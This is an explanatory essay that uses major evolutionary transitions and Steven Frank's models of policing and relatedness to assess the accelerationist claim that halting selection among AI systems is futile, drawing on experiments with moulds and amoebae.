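# Major evolutionary transitions and the claim that stopping selection among AI systems is futile

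## What does the futility claim say, and what is the reply from evolution?

The futility claim is that selection among AI systems, in which the versions that spread best crowd out the others, cannot be stopped, or that anyone who stops it will lose to those who carry on. The reply draws on major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals and plants arose from single cells in this way, and insect colonies from solitary insects. According to this reply, evolution has repeatedly suppressed competition among the parts of larger units, so it is possible to stop selection among AI systems.

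### Populations, units and transitions

Both sides rely on an idea of selection that isn't specific to genes. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith uses the term "Darwinian population" for any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin had listed the requirements in 1970. Members must vary, their differences must affect how many offspring or copies they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents. Genes in a cell, cells in a body and colonies in a forest can all meet these conditions. AI systems would meet them too if versions differ, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and some versions leave more copies or successors than others.

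One Darwinian population can contain another. The parts (genes, cells, insects) are the lower-level units, and the wholes they form (the genome, the body, the colony) are the higher-level units. Selection can act at both levels at once, and in opposite directions. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants within the body, but if they form a tumour, the body may leave fewer offspring.

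The standard list of eight transitions comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, Jablonka and Lamb (2006) ask whether each transition made formerly independent units into parts of something new. The last column of the table shows their answers.

| Before | After | New whole made of formerly independent units? |
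|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed in compartments (protocells) | Yes |
| Independent genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus and organelles) | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Not in the usual sense: a sexual population does not reproduce as a unit |
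| Single-celled eukaryotes | Multicellular organisms with differentiated cells | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not reproduce | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

The list is mixed because it uses two criteria. *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), a summary in the journal *Nature*, ties the transitions to changes in how organisms store and transmit information, which is why DNA and language are included. The book adds that entities able to replicate independently before a transition can afterwards replicate only as part of a larger whole. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper that shares the book's title, recommends keeping only this second criterion, which is the one that matters for the argument about AI. Applying it leaves the five rows marked "yes".

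Parts that join a larger whole can still come into conflict, so West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two further requirements. The parts must depend on one another for reproduction, and conflict among them must be so slight that the group acts like a single organism. Honeybee colonies meet both requirements. Human societies meet neither, and nor do slime moulds, whose cells can live singly for many generations and gather into a common body only under harsh conditions.

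The major transitions do not imply that evolution must move through fixed stages or keep to a schedule. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time. New levels of organization also do not replace the old ones. Simpler and more complex forms come to coexist, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out, and bacteria are still everywhere.

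### Where the futility claim comes from

The fullest statement of the claim comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that formed in 2022 around a writer using the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its adherents want faster technological progress, above all in AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains its popularity as a reaction against the AI safety movement and wider public unease about the technology industry. That unease was visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause developing the most powerful models for at least six months.

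*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) sets out the movement's reasoning in points, starting from physics. Fluctuation theorems relate the probability of a physical process to the probability of the same process running backwards. The more entropy the process produces, the more likely it is than its reverse, and the ratio grows exponentially. The physicist Jeremy England built on these results to propose dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. The accelerationists conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy. Because replicators do this well, and many replicators do it better than few, the accelerationists treat evolution as a special case of the principle. They see intelligence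 as a faster version of the same thing. In their view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is the process by which resources flow to the more useful among them.

The next step is a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which the Notes give as the statement that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple version takes three lines. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a population and each of its members leaves *w*ᵢ copies, so that average fitness is *w̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. In the next generation the share of type *i* is *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄*. The new average is therefore Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ²/*w̄*, and subtracting the old one gives

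*w̄*′ − *w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*.

If half the population leaves one copy each and half leaves three, the average is 2, the variance is 1, and the average in the next generation is 2.5. If everyone leaves two, the variance is zero and the average stays at 2. This calculation assumes that offspring inherit fitness exactly, whereas Fisher's own theorem counts only a heritable part of the variance. The accelerationists apply the result to whole societies, arguing that adaptation depends on variety and that rules that narrow variety therefore limit adaptation.

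The Notes then turn to what they call top-down control, arguing that regulators have only crude models of what their interventions will do. Societies are chaotic, officials see them only in part, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and the people at the top may be corrupt. Even a state that could watch everything would have to rely on models simple enough for humans to understand. The Notes therefore call accurate control "practically impossible" and attempts at it self-defeating on "sufficiently long timescales where an adaptive system would start outperforming a static one".

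Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. At a conference in 2025 he called human-like AI "inevitable" and spoke against regulation based on fear, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future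 of AI*, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

Strictly, Sutton's claim is about succession, not selection. He calls the arrival of AI "a major transition, a transition from replicators", meaning a shift from things that people copy without understanding them, such as children, to things that designers understand and build. He does not mean that parts are joining into wholes, and he allows that future AIs may not replicate at all. His argument still bears on the futility claim because two of its steps (nobody is in a position to call a halt, and the more capable win in the end) would also count against a halt to selection.

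### Three versions, and a separate claim about value

These texts run together several reasons for thinking a halt must fail.

According to the physical version of the claim, the laws of nature make stopping selection impossible, because matter undergoes selection when energy flows through it and no law or treaty can change that. The thermodynamic passages of the Notes suggest this without quite asserting it, since "favors" only means that an outcome is more probable.

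The competitive version is that somebody could stop selecting, but whoever stops will lose. On this view, a company could settle on one AI model and give up breeding new variants and keeping the best, but its rivals would go on selecting, their models would improve, and the company would eventually have no customers. The Notes' contrast between adaptive and static systems and Sutton's fourth step both belong to this version.

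According to the coordination version, a halt would hold if everyone joined it, but no one can bring such a halt about. Sutton's first step is the plainest statement of this version. The Notes add that even a controller whom everybody accepted would see too little and steer too badly. *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks* collects several names for this kind of coordination problem: multipolar trap, race to the bottom, tragedy of the commons, and Moloch. In each, everyone would do better if all held back, but each party does better by not holding back.

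The competitive and coordination versions support each other. If a company or country that halts alone will lose, the only option left is a joint halt, which, on the coordination version, nobody can arrange. But one version can hold without the other. Under a world government with no rivals, the competitive version would not apply, while the doubt about steering would remain.

The claim that a halt would be bad is separate from all three, since a person can accept the futility claim and dread what it implies, or think a halt feasible and oppose it. The accelerationists also claim that a halt would be bad. They want to follow what they call the will of the universe, and they regard holding humanity in a static equilibrium as a recipe for catastrophe. Some of them describe themselves as post-humanists who expect intelligence to move to non-biological bodies. According to the Schwartz Reisman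 Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that people should not resist the rise of AI successors and that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

A reader's comment on the Notes shows the difference. In it, a doctor tells a woman with cancer that he could treat her but that doing so would be wrong, because her death is the will of the universe and her nutrients will feed younger living things. The reader asks whether anyone finds this persuasive. The story works well enough as an objection to deriving morals from thermodynamics, but it does not answer the futility claim, because the doctor admits that he could treat her.

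### The reply

The best-known early form of the transitions argument is a piece of fiction, Scott Alexander's parable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). The Goddess of Cancer makes the first living things and commands them to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival shows the cells a vision of trees and dolphins, but they say they cannot follow her because they are built to multiply. She replies that they need not stop, because "even multiplication itself when pursued with devotion will lead to my service". The cells join into animals, which multiply far beyond the cells that stayed behind in the swamp. The pattern repeats as animals join into packs and hives, humans into villages, and villages into civilisations.

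At every stage the first goddess returns and calls on the parts to defect. Some cells obey and form tumours, some members of a tribe steal from the common store, and later there are coups and civil wars. Each defection does damage, but the wholes survive. Before the last joining, the human warriors make an argument very close to the futility claim: any tribe that gives up its weapons will fall to its neighbours. In the story, they are wrong because trade and empire make the cooperative tribes richer and stronger.

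Until the final scene of the parable, the creatures go on multiplying, only in larger units. Then the second goddess tells the humans that their nature no longer drives them to multiply at all, and they leave Earth free of that drive. Selection moving to a higher level and selection ending are different outcomes, and the parable goes from one to the other without an argument.

Forum commenters put the point more bluntly in reply to an earlier essay by Alexander about competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. One objected that the essay proves too much. If those who sacrifice the common good always outcompete those who do not, the cells of early multicellular organisms should have defected and gone back to living singly, yet bodies exist. Another answered that cancer is exactly this kind of breakdown, and that billions of years of evolution have not produced a reliable defence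 against it. The same commenter took some comfort in the fact that when a body dies of cancer, other bodies carry on much the same genes. That comfort does not extend to a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level with no rival able to challenge it, because there are no others to carry on if it fails.

In a third early form, the 1995 book is read as a catalogue of solved coordination problems. The essay *Coordination Problems in Evolution* begins with molecules that help others to copy themselves and parasites that take the help and give none. Within any one compartment, the parasites increase their share. But compartments with more helpers grow faster, and if the contents mix and separate again from time to time, helpers and parasites settle into a stable ratio. Small compartments matter a great deal because they are more likely to be free of parasites. If half of all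 molecules are parasites, a compartment of two has none one time in four, and a compartment of three has none one time in eight. Chromosomes raise a similar puzzle, because a gene that links up with others copies itself at perhaps half its former speed. The gene still benefits from linking, because linked genes enter the same daughter cell, and a daughter cell that lacks an essential gene dies.

No academic paper appears to be devoted to the argument. The nearest is by the biologist Paul Rainey, who considers in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) whether humans and AI might themselves be entering a transition, which is a different question. Assembled from the pieces above, the transitions argument looks like this:

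1. Genes, cells and insects formed Darwinian populations before they became parts of larger wholes.
2. Inside the early groups, a unit that took the benefits of cooperation and avoided the costs could leave more copies than its neighbours.
3. If this advantage always defeated attempts to suppress competition, there would be no genomes, bodies or insect colonies.
4. There are genomes, bodies and insect colonies, and natural selection produced the arrangements that restrain competition inside them, with no planner and no agreement among the parts.
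5. So the advantage of defecting does not always defeat the suppression of competition.
6. AI systems, together with the people and organisations that build and copy them, are enough like those lower-level units for some comparable arrangement to work on them.
7. So a halt to selection among AI systems is possible.

Biologists would recognise the second and fourth premises. According to Okasha's general principles, groups are prone to break down when defectors pursue their own interests, but kinship, division of labour and policing (stopping members from gaining at the group's expense) can bring interests into line. Selection between groups also has to outweigh selection within them before the group can evolve adaptations of its own. Jablonka and Lamb also attribute the stability of the new wholes to mutual dependence and policing.

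The first five premises state the commenter's objection. They do not depend on any resemblance between a cell and a language model. They count against any argument for futility that rests on a general rule about competition, because that rule also covers cells and is false of them. The step to AI depends on the sixth premise, and a defender of the futility claim can accept the first five without accepting the sixth.

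### What the reply has to show

A single clear case of the right kind would refute the physical version of the futility claim. Bodies obey thermodynamics, so if selection among a body's cells stopped, or nearly stopped, then no physical law prevents stopping it. The accelerationist can answer that selection continued among bodies. The argument then needs either a case in which selection ended altogether or a reason why stopping it at one level is enough.

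The existence of bodies is not enough to answer the competitive version, which concerns rivals. The argument also has to show that wholes that suppressed competition among their parts competed successfully against those that did not, and why. Whatever made the restraint advantageous in animals and colonies, such as size or the division of labour, would need a counterpart that benefits a company or country for ending selection among its AI systems while others continue. The benefit would have to last as long as the halt is meant to, since the Notes' prediction is about long timescales.

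Against the coordination version, it matters how the transitions happened. Cells formed bodies without negotiating an agreement, which looks encouraging for parties who cannot reach one. But natural selection produced bodies by trying very many groups and discarding the ones that fell apart. The argument therefore needs a process that could do the same among AI developers, governments or the AI systems themselves, or else a demonstration that law and enforcement can replace it. Either would have to work in a world that may not have many groups to lose.

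## When does selection favour stopping competition within a group?

The same theory of when restraint can evolve within a group applies to the biological cases, and the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank supplied its simplest mathematics. By the 1980s, biologists understood why groups of near-identical members hold together. Frank recalls in Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019) that nobody had a general explanation for why some genetically mixed groups do too. He set aside insects and human societies and considered the most basic case he could think of, a group of simple replicators competing for a fixed local resource. He published his solution in 1995 as *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* and extended it in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003).

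### How far competition goes without police

Each member of the group has a heritable trait, competitiveness, which is how much it puts into taking resources from its neighbours. The more it puts into that, the less efficiently it turns resources into offspring. Write *z*ᵢ for one member's competitiveness and *z* for the average of its group, counting the member itself. The member's share of what the group produces, compared with an average member's share, is *z*ᵢ/*z*. The group's output is 1 − *z*, which is 1 if nobody competes and 0 if everybody competes flat out. Multiplying the two gives the member's fitness:

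*w* = (*z*ᵢ / *z*)(1 − *z*).

In a group of four members, each with competitiveness 0.5, every member has a fitness of 0.5. If one member raises its competitiveness to 0.6, the group's average rises to 0.525 and its output falls to 0.475. That member's fitness rises to about 0.54, while the fitness of each of the other three falls to about 0.45. The member has therefore gained by making the group as a whole worse off.

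Competition doesn't escalate without limit, because a member that grabs a larger share also lives on the group's reduced output. How much of the damage comes back to it depends on relatedness, *r*, which is how much more alike in heritable traits the members of a group are than random members of the whole population. It usually runs from 0 to 1. In this model, *r* is how much the group's average competitiveness rises when a member's own competitiveness rises by one unit. Identical members all share any gene that makes one of them more competitive, so the average rises by the full unit and *r* is 1. Among strangers, a member shifts the average only through its own contribution to it. Frank counts the member as part of its group, so *r* is 1/4 for four strangers and 1/100 for a hundred.

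The level at which competition settles now takes a few lines. Suppose a member's competitiveness goes up by a tiny amount *e*.

1. Its own competitiveness has grown by the proportion *e*/*z*, and the group average has grown by the proportion *re*/*z*. Its share therefore grows by the proportion (1 − *r*)*e*/*z*.
2. The group's output falls by *re*, which is the proportion *re*/(1 − *z*) of what it was.
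3. Selection raises competitiveness as long as the gain in share is larger than the loss of output, and lowers it when the loss is larger. It comes to rest where the two are equal: (1 − *r*)/*z* = *r*/(1 − *z*).
4. Multiplying out gives 1 − *r* − *z* + *rz* = *rz*, and so *z*\* = 1 − *r*.

Frank gets the same answer by differentiating *w* and setting the result to zero. With an *r* of 0.25, competitiveness settles at 0.75 and the group produces a quarter of what it could. If competitiveness is 0.5, a small increase gains three times as much from a larger share as it loses from lower output, so competitiveness rises. At 0.9, the loss is three times the gain, so competitiveness falls. With an *r* of 1, there is no competition and output is full.

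At equilibrium, every member is equally competitive, so each gets the same share as if nobody had competed. The three quarters lost to competition is therefore wasted. Frank calls this the tragedy of the commons and considers it the main obstacle to forming a larger unit from smaller ones. A larger unit can form only if relatedness is very high or something else limits competition.

### Paying to restrain others

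Frank's candidate is policing, which members pay for out of their own resources. The model needs a second heritable trait for this. Let *a*ᵢ be how much one member invests in policing and *a* the group's average, so that *a* = 1 would disable all competition. Let *c* be the cost, the fraction of a member's vigour that one unit of policing uses up. If competing itself costs the competitor nothing, fitness becomes

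*w* = (1 − *ca*ᵢ) × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*z*ᵢ/*z*] × [1 − (1 − *a*)*z*].

The first factor is the vigour the member has left after policing. The second is its share of the group's resources, of which a portion *a* is divided equally and members compete for the rest. The third is the group's output, which only unpoliced competition reduces.

Without policing, a population settles at *z*\* = 1 − *r*, with an output of *r*. A member with a mutation for a small amount of policing, *e*, loses a proportion *ce* of its vigour. Average policing in its group rises by *re*, which cancels *re*(1 − *r*) of the competition and raises output by the same amount, a proportional gain of (1 − *r*)*e*. Policing therefore spreads when *c* < 1 − *r*, which Frank writes as *r* < 1 − *c*. Relatedness must also be above zero, because at zero a member's behaviour does not change its group's average.

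High relatedness favours most kinds of helping, but it works against stopping competition within a group. Two cases with the same cost, *c* = 0.5, show why. At that cost, selection favours stopping competition only when *r* is below 0.5.

With *r* at 0.25, the unpoliced group produces 0.25. A mutant that invests 0.01 in policing gives up 0.5% of its vigour and raises its group's output to 0.251875, an improvement of 0.75%. It ends up about 0.25% ahead, so policing spreads. With *r* at 0.75, the unpoliced group already produces 0.75. The same mutant again gives up 0.5% of its vigour and raises output by the same absolute amount, to 0.751875, but this is an improvement of only 0.25%, so the mutant ends up behind. Nearly identical members already restrain themselves, which leaves little for policing to recover. If *r* is 1, there is nothing to police, and the mutant gives up vigour for no gain.

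| Group | *r* | Competitiveness without police | Output without police | Policing can spread if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strangers | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 strangers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Large brood of full siblings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identical members | 1 | 0 | 1 | No cost is low enough |

This pattern is a testable prediction. *The evolution of competition and policing* notes that, "contrary to simple expectation", both the theory and data from wasps show the most policing in the least related groups.

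The rule *r* < 1 − *c* holds for mutations of small effect but can fail for large ones. In the group of four strangers, with a cost of 0.5, a mutant that went straight to full policing would have a fitness of about 0.22, less than the 0.25 it would have had without policing. Policing therefore has to build up gradually in this model. With these values it rises until *a* is two thirds. Output has then doubled to 0.5, and fitness is a third once the cost of policing is included. If the cost is only 0.1, policing rises until it is complete, and members end with a fitness of 0.9, more than three times that of members of an unpoliced group.

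The model's most important consequence for the futility claim is that unilateral restraint can win, because a group that suppresses its internal competition outproduces groups that don't. This result depends on the assumption that members fight over a fixed resource and that fighting never makes any of them more productive. Someone who thinks competition between AI systems improves them would reject that assumption.

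Policing also does not make members less competitive. In the example with a cost of 0.5, competitiveness doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 as policing rises, because members now have to put part of their competitive effort into getting past the police. Frank compares this to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which explodes at the surface. If policing vanished from such a group, the formula would give a negative output, meaning that the group would collapse. However, if competitiveness has a cost of its own, it can fall under strong policing, because competing then brings that cost and no benefit.

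Members need not share the work of policing equally. In Frank (1996), members with more resources use a smaller fraction of them to make the same investment in policing. Even small differences in resources lead the stronger members to police much more, and the weaker ones soon stop policing altogether.

In everything so far, the police benefit at once from a more productive group. Driving a cheat out of the group may bring no benefit until later, and Frank's 2003 paper has a separate model for that. Members interact twice. Those who cooperate pay a cost *d* for doing so, and they can also pay to expel selfish members after the first round. If *K* is the weight of the second round relative to the first, expulsion spreads from zero when

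*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*).

With *K* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, expulsion evolves at any cost below 0.8 when *r* is 0.1, but only at costs below 0.2 when *r* is 0.4. It cannot spread when *r* is 0.5 or higher, so low relatedness again favours enforcement. However, members who cooperate but leave the expelling to others do better than those who do it. Frank argues that groups with more enforcers do better in the second round, which partly offsets this advantage. The offset is small in large groups of strangers.

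### What has to be true of the groups

This result depends on the factor 1 − *z*, the group's output. Without it, a member's fitness would be *z*ᵢ/*z*, and more competitive members would always have an advantage unless all members were identical. The factor belongs in the formula only if groups that produce more leave more descendants. There must therefore be many groups, and each group's contribution to the next generation must depend on its output. With only one group, the factor no longer restrains competition.

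The groups must also differ from one another. Relatedness (*r*), as Frank uses it, equals the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. If every group had the same mix of grabbers and restrained members, *r* would be zero, no group would outproduce another because of its members' restraint, and neither restraint nor policing could spread. Groups differ a great deal when each starts from one founder, and hardly at all when each draws many members at random from a common pool.

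Timing also matters, because members usually reproduce faster than groups do, and a trait can spread inside a group for many generations before the group suffers for it. Frank gives the example of cancer. Tumour cells usually cannot infect another body, but they still spread while their own body lasts. The faster members evolve relative to the turnover of groups, the more damage competition can do before selection between groups corrects it.

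Frank simplifies the mathematics by treating competitiveness and policing as uncorrelated traits, which is a good approximation when mutations are small and there is little genetic variation. When mutations and variation are large, he says, the models still illustrate the basic processes but may not describe the full course of evolution.

A harder objection is that high relatedness may not be enough to stop competition in large groups. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* points out that bodies and big insect colonies have so many members that one more or one fewer makes almost no difference. Frank's formula, *z*\* = 1 − *r*, assumes that a group's output falls in proportion to its members' grabbing. If losing one worker's contribution hardly changes output, the harm from that worker's grabbing is close to zero, and relatedness does little to favour restraint. The paper proposes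 coercion as the solution. If it is right, even groups of close relatives may depend on enforcement more than the formula suggests.

It would also be a mistake to assume the model fits every transition. Okasha thinks such general principles are probably relevant to all of them, but he warns that explanations this abstract leave out much of what biologists want to know. He cites work by Rainey and colleagues on bacteria, where researchers had been labelling any substance a microbe secretes a "public good" without checking whether making it reduced the microbe's fitness or whether it was useful to others, and so had assumed in advance that there was a problem of cheating to solve.

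### Joining relatives and joining strangers

The biologist David Queller divides the transitions into two kinds. In fraternal transitions, close relatives join, as when single cells gave rise to bodies. In egalitarian transitions, the units are unrelated and may belong to different species, as when two simple cells merged into the ancestor of all cells with a nucleus. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adopted the distinction, describing the units as like in fraternal transitions and unlike in egalitarian ones.

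Fraternal groups can begin through the advantage of numbers, since even identical members may do better together than apart, and division of labour can come later. Egalitarian partners bring different abilities from the start, but they lack the restraint that comes from relatedness. A gene that makes its bearer show restraint towards a partner from another species does not help copies of itself in that partner. It can spread only if the partner's success benefits the bearer or its descendants in some other way, most dependably when the two reproduce together.

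Suppose a bacterium living inside a host leaves ten descendants through the host's eggs and ten more by infecting other hosts. A mutant that drains the host leaves half as many through eggs but twice as many by infection. It has 25 descendants to the original strain's 20, so it spreads. If the bacteria can't infect other hosts, the mutant leaves only five descendants to the original strain's ten, and it dies out. When bacteria can spread only through the host's reproduction, a strain that harms the host reduces its own number of descendants.

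This happened with mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, which descend from free-living bacteria. Oxford University Press' *Cooperation and the history of life* describes the bacteria and their host cells as a team that started to reproduce as a team. Partners that don't reproduce together can leave more easily. Many plants, for example, trade with fungi on their roots, but the association ends if the plant can get the same nutrients more easily elsewhere.

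Even when a host and its symbionts (its resident partners) reproduce together, the symbionts can compete with one another for places in the next generation, because a host usually carries many of them. Frank's first formula applies to this competition too. If a host inherits equal numbers of symbionts from each of two unrelated parents, relatedness among the symbionts is 0.5, and half of their potential output is wasted. If they all come from one parent and are identical, relatedness is 1 and none is wasted. Hosts can therefore gain by keeping symbiont lineages apart. They can also set aside a few randomly chosen symbionts for the eggs early in development, after which the others can help their own kind only by helping the host.

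Hosts can keep lineages apart, as leaf-cutting ants do with the fungus they grow for food. Bot and colleagues (2001), whose work Frank reviews, built small colonies from ants of one nest and gave them fungus from that nest or from another. The ants always tended their own fungus and chewed up some, but not all, of the foreign strains. The fungi gain no competitive advantage from this, but the ants avoid the losses that fighting between strains could cause.

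It is less clear how such control gets started. Rolf Hoekstra pointed out in 1987 that when a host prevents mixing, its symbionts become less competitive only over generations, and selection cannot favour a trait now for a benefit that arrives later. Control can still spread if it brings some immediate advantage, for example because it shuts out parasites that enter when lineages mix, or because symbionts fight harder as soon as they meet another lineage. Otherwise, groups of hosts have to compete with one another for long enough for the delayed benefit to matter.

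## How do bodies keep their cells from competing?

A human body has roughly 40 trillion cells, and almost none of them will leave descendants outside it, although their distant single-celled ancestors all reproduced for themselves. The main reason these cells don't fight over the body's resources is that their relatedness is close to 1. In Frank's formula, competition settles at zero when relatedness is 1. Bodies keep relatedness that high through the way they reproduce, and many add further restraints.

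### Starting again from one cell

Most animals and plants begin as a single fertilised egg. This single-cell bottleneck makes the cells of a body nearly identical genetically, because they all descend from one cell. Mutations still arise as the body grows, and some turn a cell into what biologists call a cheat, which takes the benefits of the group without contributing its share. But the bottleneck separates cheats from cooperators in the next generation.

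Suppose a tenth of a parent's cells are cheats and any cell is equally likely to found an offspring. If each offspring starts from one cell, nine in ten have no cheats and the rest consist entirely of cheats. The all-cheat bodies do badly because they have no cooperators to exploit, so selection among bodies removes them. If each offspring starts from ten cells drawn at random, only about 35% have no cheats, and nearly all the rest are mixtures in which cheats can exploit cooperators.

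*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) tested this on the mould *Neurospora crassa*. The mould grows as a network of threads, and neighbouring networks can fuse, letting cell nuclei move between them, so the nuclei are the units that cooperate or cheat. The researchers kept eight lines of a normal strain, sown so densely that each line's spores fused into one colony, and eight lines of a mutant that cannot fuse, so that each spore grew into its own colony. After 31 rounds of growth and transfer, every fusing line produced fewer spores than the ancestor, on average a third as many. The spore yield of the non-fusing lines had not changed significantly.

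All eight fusing lines contained cheats. When grown alone, one cheat strain produced about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor, and another produced about 7 times fewer. Both increased their share of the population when they fused with the ancestor, mostly by reducing its yield. After another ten rounds, cheats had completely displaced the cooperators in one line and coexisted with them in the other seven. In one of those seven, the cheats did well when rare but badly when common.

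Both treatments passed through a single-cell stage in every round, because the researchers transferred spores. This bottleneck did not protect the fusing lines, since the descendants of different spores merged again straight away. A bottleneck restrains competition only if the groups stay separate afterwards. Wild *Neurospora* has recognition genes that largely confine fusion to close relatives. The comparison is imperfect, because the two treatments used different strains, and some of the lines that could not fuse also contained low-yield types. Bastiaans and colleagues suspect that these types live on enzymes that leak from neighbouring colonies.

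The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, does not begin its multicellular stage with a single-cell bottleneck. When its cells starve, they gather into a shared fruiting body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the other 80% to where they can disperse as spores. A strain that puts more than its share of cells into the spores benefits from the stalk that other strains build.

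In 2011, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published an experiment under conditions that favoured such strains. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues describe its design in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023). The team started 24 lines from one clone and began every round with a million thoroughly mixed spores, so a new mutant nearly always had neighbours without the mutation. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer make a fruiting body by themselves, and the highest share in any line was 69%. In mixtures with the ancestor, spore production fell rapidly as the share of these clones rose.

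Cells that spend most of their lives apart might also lose the ability to build a fruiting body through a mutation that makes them better at feeding. Walker and colleagues tested this by repeating the evolution experiment without the multicellular stage. Clones that could not form fruiting bodies then hardly increased, so their advantage must come from something that happens in the group, most likely cheating. Sequencing also supported this explanation. The team found small mutations in 29 genes. Of these, 28 had a single variant each, while *grlG* had ten, as well as five larger rearrangements.

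In this experiment, the researchers did the mixing. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues found in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that relatedness within wild fruiting bodies is so high that destructive cheats should not spread. Biologists have not found any clone in nature that depends on exploiting others to make spores. The experiment therefore ran the transition in reverse. When the researchers removed the arrangement that kept relatives together, cooperation decayed within a few hundred generations, although no one was selecting for its decay.

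But cheating does not always decide the outcome at low relatedness. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. After ten rounds, one strain had taken over all the high-relatedness populations, while three strains predominated in all the low-relatedness ones. Relatedness had a large and repeatable effect, but differences in cheating did not account for it.

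### Staying together and coming together

The laboratory lines cover a few hundred generations. To study a much longer period, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species from nearly every branch of life that has become multicellular. In 149 of them, groups form when cells stay attached to their parent cell, which makes the group a clone. In the other 19, separate cells come together.

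The researchers found that nine of the twelve lineages that form clonal groups had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells. None of the five lineages whose cells come together to form groups had done so, although nothing in principle prevents a species from gathering its cells in every generation. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many types of cell and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly a hundred times as many cells per group and three times the proportion of sterile cells, but these two differences were not statistically significant, because there are few independent origins to compare and species vary widely.

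Starting from one cell raises relatedness, and the shared developmental history may also make it easier for cells to coordinate. Fisher and colleagues reply that this explains which arrangements are possible, not why selection favours them. The comparison alone can't show how much each effect contributes. The *Neurospora* result bears more directly on conflict, because the loss of yield there came from mutants that gained at the expense of others.

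The bottleneck may have evolved for a reason other than controlling conflict. In the model in *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles*, releasing one cell at a time is often the best way to reproduce because it keeps the parent group as large as possible, which preserves the benefits of size. A group that reproduces this way has clonal offspring as a side effect. If many bottlenecks began like this, restraint among cells was a by-product of a trait that was useful immediately. That avoids the difficulty that hosts of symbionts face when the benefit of control arrives generations later.

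### Setting aside the germ line, and controlling the rest

Early in development, most animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. These cells form the germ line, and all the others make up the soma. A mutant liver cell may multiply, but its descendants can't become eggs or sperm, so they die with the body. Germ-line cells also divide fewer times, which leaves fewer chances for mutation.

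*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* models a germ line with a single probability, γ. With probability γ, a group founds a new group from a cell that has the same genes as its own founder. Otherwise, it picks any of its cells at random. If a group was founded by a cooperator and a tenth of its cells are now cheats, the chance that a new group starts from a cheat is one in ten when γ is 0 and one in a hundred when γ is 0.9. In the simulations, a germ line generally helped cooperation to evolve.

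A tumour can still spread until the body dies, so animals also control their cells directly. Most cells divide only when they receive chemical signals from others, and they stop dividing when their DNA is damaged. If they cannot repair the damage, they usually kill themselves, a process called programmed cell death. Immune cells also destroy cells that display abnormal proteins on their surface. Bastiaans and colleagues compare such controls in mammals to the policing of workers in insect colonies.

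In Frank's model, policing has no net benefit among identical members. This does not rule out the body's controls on its cells, because the model leaves out two facts about large bodies. They copy their genomes so many times that their cells do not stay identical, and a single runaway lineage can cause cancer and kill the whole body. The model still suggests that policing among close relatives must use few resources, and controls that each cell carries out on itself may well do so.

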